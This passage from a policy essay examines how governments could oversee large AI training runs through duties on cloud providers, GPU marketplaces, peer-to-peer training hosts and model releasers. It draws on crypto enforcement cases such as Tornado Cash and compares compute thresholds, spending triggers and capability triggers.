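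The ruling did not protect programs that somebody can still change, and it did not decide whether the developers had broken the law. Prosecutors had already charged one of them, Roman Storm, in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

Storm argued that he could not be a money transmitter because he never controlled users' coins, a test close to FinCEN's from 2019. The judge, Katherine Polk Failla, rejected the argument in 2024, ruling that the criminal statute does not require control. At trial, prosecutors pointed to the parts of the business that people did run, such as the website, and to the developers' profits from a token. They also argued that Storm knew criminals were using the service and could have done more to stop them. These arguments are close to the reasoning in the file-sharing cases about software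 makers who encouraged piracy.

In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the unlicensed-business charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and she had not ruled when prosecutors asked in March 2026 to retry him on the two undecided charges. In 2024 a Dutch court had sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years for money laundering, and he appealed.

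Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior US Justice Department official, said that the department would not bring new charges of unlicensed money transmission against developers of truly decentralised software who have no control over users' money. A later administration could drop this policy.

### American rules that Congress and the Treasury abandoned

Congress has also pulled back. A 2021 law widened the definition of a "broker" that must report customers' sales to the tax authorities, and in December 2024 the Treasury applied it to decentralised exchanges, on which buyers and sellers trade through programs. Because the programs could not file a form, the rule placed the duty on whoever ran the website or app that customers used to reach them. Opponents argued that those operators did not hold customers' money and often did not know who the customers were. Congress repealed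 the rule, and President Trump signed the repeal in April 2025. The special procedure Congress used stops the Treasury from issuing a substantially similar rule without a new law.

The Treasury has also withdrawn several proposals. A 2020 proposal would have lowered from $3,000 to $250 the threshold at which firms must collect and pass on information about cross-border transfers. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew it in November 2026 because more than five years had passed and the industry had changed, according to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026). A month earlier, the Treasury had withdrawn proposals on mixing services and on wallets that users control themselves.

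The CLARITY Act, a US bill, would settle which agency regulates which crypto-assets. The House passed it by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, but it got only 49 of the 60 votes it needed in a Senate procedural vote on 15 September 2026. In December, MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026) described it as stalled. Senator-elect Andy Barr wants the regulators to use its provisions as a blueprint for their own rules. Lemmers (2026) points out in *SEC's 'Innovation Exemption' Isn't A Substitute For Legislation* that, for now, the United States has no new statute dividing responsibility between the regulators.

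The House version would have exempted several supporting activities from much of the regulation, though not from the rules against fraud. These activities included publishing software, operating a node (a computer that helps to run a network) and "providing computational work". The exemption was written for blockchains, but it is relevant to hosts because it suggests that many lawmakers do not regard supplying computation to a network as running it.

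### Are the owners of chips easier to hold responsible?

Authorities have usually found someone to hold responsible when they looked for the people with money or power in a network. They reached the founders of bZeroX, large investors in Lido (at least provisionally) and a developer of Tornado Cash. The US Treasury failed when it tried to sanction Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs. In a pooled training run, the equivalent people are the coordinator and perhaps the largest voters.

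Enforcement took a long time. The case against Ooki DAO lasted almost nine months from complaint to judgment, even though nobody defended it, and Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm went on trial six years after the service started. A 90-day AI training run would have finished well within either period.

Hosts are different because they own physical hardware. A server with eight H100s has a seller, an address and an electricity bill, and its owner can refuse to let others use it. It is plainly somebody's property, so the reasoning in *Van Loon* would not protect it. Export controls already apply to such chips.

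A training run needs dedicated chips for weeks or months, so hosts can also slow or stop it if enough of them disconnect. Nobody had that power over Tornado Cash. Its programs remained available through more than two years of sanctions because Ethereum's many operators kept the whole blockchain running and could not easily remove one service from it. A regulator might not have to reach many hosts, because the organiser may operate most of the chips itself, as Pluralis did for at least part of its run.

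Financial regulators have not held people responsible for a network just because they own its machines. FinCEN's 2019 guidance covered cryptocurrency mining pools, in which many people combine their computers and a leader distributes the proceeds. Under the guidance, distributing the proceeds does not make the leader a money transmitter unless the leader also holds the members' coins for them. An ordinary member who contributes eight chips to an AI training run has an even stronger case for exemption than a pool leader. Making that member answer for the model's safety would depart from how financial regulators have treated similar people. An order to disconnect from a particular run would be easier to justify, because the member can obey it without knowing anything about the model.

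Payments may offer another way to identify the people involved. A host that earns tokens usually has to sell them to pay for electricity, and a regulated exchange will know the seller's name. The sale would not show how much the host had computed, but investigators could match the payment to the network's public ledger.

An order to disconnect the chips would have to come during training, because once participants hold full copies of the finished model, as in Covenant-72B, disconnecting the chips no longer removes it. The weights are then much like Tornado Cash's programs: anyone with a copy can use them, and no one person can withdraw them.

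## Which duties fit clouds, marketplaces and peer-to-peer networks?

A duty on a supplier is useful only if the supplier has the information it needs, can stop the service and can afford the work. A large cloud usually meets all three conditions. The owner of a single server can always switch it off, but often lacks the information and the money.

The table applies these conditions to six duties that lawmakers have adopted or researchers have proposed. A "small host" here owns one server with eight H100s.

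| Duty | Large cloud | Marketplace | Peer-to-peer network | Cost to a small host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify customers above a capacity threshold | Fits well | Fits the platform, not the hosts | Fits badly; hosts may see only a cryptographic key | None if the platform does it; about $10,800 a year if the host must |
| Report large workloads | Fits well for chip-hours, less well for what the chips did | Fits the platform for chip-hours | Only the coordinator or a public record has the total | Little, unless the host must install monitoring software |
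| Send reports to a regulator that adds them up | Fits if all clouds identify customers in the same way | Fits the platform | Fits only if somebody reports for the whole network | None, if the reporting level is high enough |
| Duties on the coordinator of a run | The customer performs them; the cloud can confirm its figures | The customer performs them; the platform can confirm its figures | Fits a named coordinator; useless without one | None |
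| Duties on chip sellers or registered owners | Fits well | Finds the hosts but not the customer | Finds the hosts but not the purpose | A form for each server, or questions from the seller |
| Duties on whoever releases the model | No role for the cloud | No role for the platform | Fits if somebody identifiable releases the model | None |

### Identifying and reporting large customers

Customer identification best suits large clouds, because they have the billing records, the staff and the power to close accounts. Egan and Heim thought these checks would also be useful if the US government barred providers from supplying above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List.

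A marketplace platform can do the same work, but its hosts can't. By the lower of the US Commerce Department's estimates, its 2024 proposal would cost each provider about $10,800 a year. A small host that rented out its server every hour of the year would earn $105,000 to $210,000, so compliance would take 5–10% of its revenue. Commerce also expected each identity check to cost about $39, while a customer pays $12 to $24 to rent the whole server for an hour. A host would therefore lose money on every one-hour rental to a new customer, whereas a platform would need to check that customer only once for all its hosts.

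In a peer-to-peer network, hosts would have to identify the coordinator, because it uses the chips they supply. Participants in Covenant-72B could have done this easily, since Covenant AI ran the project under its own name. If the coordinator is known only by a key on a public ledger, a host can either leave or continue without knowing who the coordinator is. A law could require hosts to leave, but few owners of a single server would hear of it.

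Reporting is a heavier duty than identification because the supplier must give the government the customer's details. Since a cloud provider can only guess what the chips were doing, a report should probably include only the customer's identity, the dates and the chip-hours, and the regulator can ask the customer about the rest. Marketplace hosts would also not have to install monitoring software.

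### Adding the reports together

According to Ansari, customer checks are straightforward at one provider but hard to coordinate across several. Pooling reports would address this, and the number of reports looks manageable.

A rule could require suppliers to report every customer that could have performed 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which takes about 325 H100s at 40% of peak speed. Epoch AI has counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Even if customers rented all of them in blocks just large enough to trigger a report, suppliers would send about 48,000 reports every 90 days, or 196,000 a year. US banks file more than 100 times as many cash reports a year. But most of the computing reports would concern companies that had broken no rule, and the regulator would need far more time to follow them up than suppliers would need to file them.

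Some evaders would try to stop their computing use from being added up across suppliers by using a different identity at each one. Clouds could look for traffic between the parts of a training run, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that a developer can disguise the pattern. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and they could have delayed some exchanges to make the pattern harder to spot.

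A marketplace platform could report one total for all its hosts. The coordinator of a pooled run could do the same, since it already needs the run's total to decide when training is finished.

### The coordinator, the owner and the release

The coordinator has the information, and usually some power over the run, so current laws are right to start with a developer. Lawmakers could add a light duty for pooled runs, requiring the coordinator to tell hosts who it is, how much compute it expects the run to use, and whether it has notified a regulator. A host that received no such statement would have a clear reason to leave.

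A duty on the coordinator has no effect if a network has no coordinator. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes a network in which the machines start and assign tasks themselves. New machines join without anyone's approval and prove their work cryptographically, and the network keeps running when a machine fails. No training network had fully reached that stage by mid-2025, although it is a stated goal of Prime Intellect. The tests of control that financial regulators use would help only if somebody still had special powers over the network.

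Even a network like that runs on servers that somebody bought, so duties on sellers and owners reach a responsible person where the other duties may not. But they do little to address how that person uses the chips, and a seller can't recall a chip it has sold.

A register of owners would give regulators some control after the sale, because they could order the owners of particular machines to disconnect from a run. Malaysia is planning a similar duty. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their graphics chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Large data centres can easily supply such figures, but a register of every gaming card would be expensive and immediately out of date, since people resell cards privately.

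Duties that apply when a model is released require nothing from compute suppliers. They also suit pooled training runs fairly well, because somebody usually uploads the weights, and a model-sharing site could ask that person to name the provider and state the training compute. However, these duties come too late to stop the training, and they do not reach a developer that uses a model secretly.

Release is also the last point at which a regulator can expect to find one party responsible for an open model. Among those who run the model after release, Ansari distinguishes networks that spread it across many machines, which have an identity that a regulator can monitor, from a person who runs it alone at home. Nobody supervises that person's machine, and the only remaining controls are on the chips.

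### Which hosts should be exempt?

An evader can use any exemption to work out how small to make each rental. The table shows what a customer could do without being identified if each supplier checked only customers who rented more than a given capacity. It assumes H100s running at 40% of peak speed and costing $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

| Threshold at each supplier | H100s a customer can rent unchecked | Daily rent | Suppliers needed for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | Suppliers needed for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
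|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP | 757 | $27,000–55,000 | 5 | 43 |
| 1,000,000 TPP | 63 | $2,300–4,500 | 52 | 516 |
| 100,000 TPP | 6 | $220–430 | 542 | about 5,400 |

The first threshold, from the US export rule of November 2026, is too high to catch a developer willing to use five clouds. The lowest would require a check on anyone who rented a single eight-chip server. A threshold of about 1,000,000 TPP seems a reasonable compromise. Customers at that level spend thousands of dollars a day and can tolerate an identity check, while an evader would have to use 52 suppliers and make 52 small clusters work together.

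The same figure could decide which hosts are exempt from paperwork. The platform or coordinator should still include every host's capacity in its own total, as a money-transfer company has to add up payments made through its agents. Otherwise, a marketplace could assemble 3,300 H100s from exempt hosts and report nothing. Commerce refused to exempt small firms in 2024 because of the threat from hackers, but that reason is much weaker for training runs.

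Some pooled runs would fall below the threshold even if all the hosts' computing capacity were added together. Covenant-72B had about 17 participants at a time. If each had exactly eight B200 chips, the minimum that Covenant AI expected, the whole network would have had about 41% of the export rule's 12,000,000 TPP.

Regulators might try to catch runs like this by repeatedly lowering the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments could restrain dangerous AI development, discusses what they could do if developers could train dangerous models across many small, unmonitored clusters. Governments could limit the memory in such clusters, or they could start monitoring at a smaller cluster size, which would make tracking harder and more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or give the job to intelligence agencies.

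### Are suppliers useful checkpoints at all?

Heim, Egan and their colleagues base their case on how few companies can supply large training runs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add that chips, unlike data or models, are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain.

Ownership of the chips has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The other 29% is still about 4.6 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, and a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs less than 1% of that. Checks at only the five largest firms would therefore leave a determined developer with many other options, so the scheme would have to include many smaller clouds as well.

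Mueller (2024) argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* that AI is an outgrowth of ordinary computing, made of devices, networks, data and software, rather than a separate thing to govern. On this view, governing AI would in effect mean controlling chips, clouds, networks and software together. Mueller argues that this would harm free expression, competition and experimentation, and concentrate power in ways that could backfire on those who asked for it. It also may not work, because no state has authority over the whole system.

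The proposals for small clusters support Mueller's warning. A regulator that starts by regulating a few frontier developers and ends up asking internet providers to inspect traffic has moved a long way towards controlling computing in general.

A regulator can choose how much computing to cover. A check on customers who rent more than 63 H100s does not require a definition of AI, and it leaves nearly all uses of computers alone. Similarly, banks report large cash payments without the government controlling every purchase. Mueller's objection is therefore much stronger against universal monitoring than against a high threshold, although a high threshold will miss some small pooled runs.

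Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House's science and technology office, criticized compute thresholds in a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He argues that lawmakers can't keep a threshold current by raising it, because they would then miss small models that have become as capable as earlier large ones. Eighteen months after GPT-4 appeared, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original on important tests, though GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion.

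Ball also argues that if customer checks depend on a per-facility limit, evaders will know exactly how small to make each part of a training run. In 2024 he did not know whether anyone could train a model across data centres owned by different companies, and he thought training was unlikely ever to spread over millions of personal devices. Since then, machines with different owners have trained models together, though only on a small scale.

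A developer that splits a run must still count all of its compute, and pooling suppliers' reports would address the problem that each supplier sees only its own part. Ball also uses "decentralised" for a single company that trains across its own sites, but that company still knows its total compute. His argument about efficiency is harder to answer, since cloud reports will not find a dangerous model that needed little compute. That is a good reason to revise the threshold often and to avoid relying on suppliers alone.

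He was less successful as a forecaster of policy. He expected Commerce to finalise its customer-check proposal, which it never did.

### Regulating the company or the capability instead

Compute thresholds suited a period when developers improved models mainly by making them larger, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. If other methods matter more, a regulator may prefer a different trigger.

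In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI companies rather than particular models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a law would not need rules for whether a failed run counts as training compute, or when a modified model becomes a new one. It could also cover risks that do not depend on any one model, such as a spy in the company or the theft of a secret training method.

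At today's prices, such a trigger might cover much the same companies as a threshold of 10^26 operations. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs account for about 10–23% of companies' research and development spending on compute. A company that spent $1 billion on compute alone would therefore spend roughly $96–226 million on final runs, and renting the compute for one run of 10^26 FLOP costs $105–211 million.

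A spending trigger would also avoid part of the suppliers' counting problem, because a company that rents from four clouds already adds up the bills in its own accounts. It could divide its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking law and other fields already have tests for common control. They expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are large enough to matter.

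The main weakness of a spending trigger is that it would miss almost all pooled runs. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, six start-ups working on decentralised training had raised about $145 million between them by mid-2025, and could not have reached $1 billion even combined. Covenant-72B's compute would have cost at most about $1 million to rent. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this. They would still want special rules for the largest developers, because the most advanced models are likely to create new risks first.

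The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, prefers a trigger based on what models can do. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, develop a definition with industry and update it as the technology changes. The EU's AI Act partly takes this approach by defining high-impact capabilities in comparison with the most advanced models. California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

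Regulating models by capability is the most direct approach, because people care about what a model can do rather than how many operations went into it. But dangerous abilities tend to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would also have a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring the developer under the law. Neither a cloud provider nor a host can apply a capability test. Capability tests therefore fit a model's release better than its training, while a compute threshold can be used earlier to decide who should run them.

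### Would customers move abroad?

Demand has moved before, from China to Malaysia and its neighbours after the US restricted chip sales. Heim and colleagues think their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, and a Lawfare article likewise concludes that effective compute governance has to be international.

How easily a developer can avoid a duty by moving work abroad depends on the duty. A customer check under American law no longer applies once the customer signs with a foreign cloud. The November export rule also covers American chips in data centres in other countries, so moving the work helps less. Moving does not help with the EU's duties on release, which depend on where the developer offers the model. A peer-to-peer network doesn't need to move, since it can drop hosts in one country and accept others elsewhere.

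Heim and colleagues expect only a limited effect on competition, because the checks they propose would apply to workloads costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The Georgetown research centre CSET finds compute triggers appealing because they automatically exempt smaller developers. Both points depend on a high threshold. If the EU's 10^23 figure triggered duties on suppliers, a marketplace would have to check customers who spent $100,000, and a large cloud could spread the cost of checking over far more sales than the marketplace could.

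When fewer firms control the chips, it is easier to enforce rules through them, but those firms also have more power over everyone else. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that in 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's competition authority were examining the ties between large clouds and AI companies. Several large clouds also build their own models, so a duty to collect customers' ownership details and training plans would give them information about their competitors. That problem would be smaller if customers sent their plans directly to the regulator and the cloud confirmed only the chip-hours.

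### What could heavy duties cost decentralised AI?

Supporters of decentralised AI want an alternative to a few large companies. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that if developers could break training into pieces small enough for consumer machines, networks of smaller actors could train capable models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* adds that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from political and economic dependence on a few providers.

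Ball sees gains for academics and start-ups too. Most universities have at most a few hundred AI chips, which all their researchers share. If eleven universities pooled 300 H100s each for 90 days, they could reach about 10^25 FLOP. Each would own chips totalling about 4.7 million TPP, so all eleven would have to register and report under a duty on every host above 1,000,000 TPP, but only the coordinating university would under a duty on the coordinator.

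Another possible benefit is training on private data. Car makers, for example, hold large amounts of driving data that they are reluctant to give an AI developer. Some training methods leave the data where it is and send only changes to the model, which might also let countries cooperate without moving data across borders. A duty to identify the project's coordinator would not by itself remove this benefit, but a duty to let platforms or regulators inspect each host's jobs might, because data owners would take part only if nobody else could see their data.

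So far the benefits are mostly promises. Covenant-72B needed data-centre chips that few individuals own, and Pluralis itself seems to have operated most of the capacity used for Pluralis-8B.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* recommends judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger that decentralised models add to what people can already do with other models. It takes no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad. If decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve, governments may not need to intervene. The case for intervening is stronger if a network without a central operator could both train a capable model and run it at scale. At present, anyone who runs an open model for many users normally needs a data centre, which a government can order to stop.
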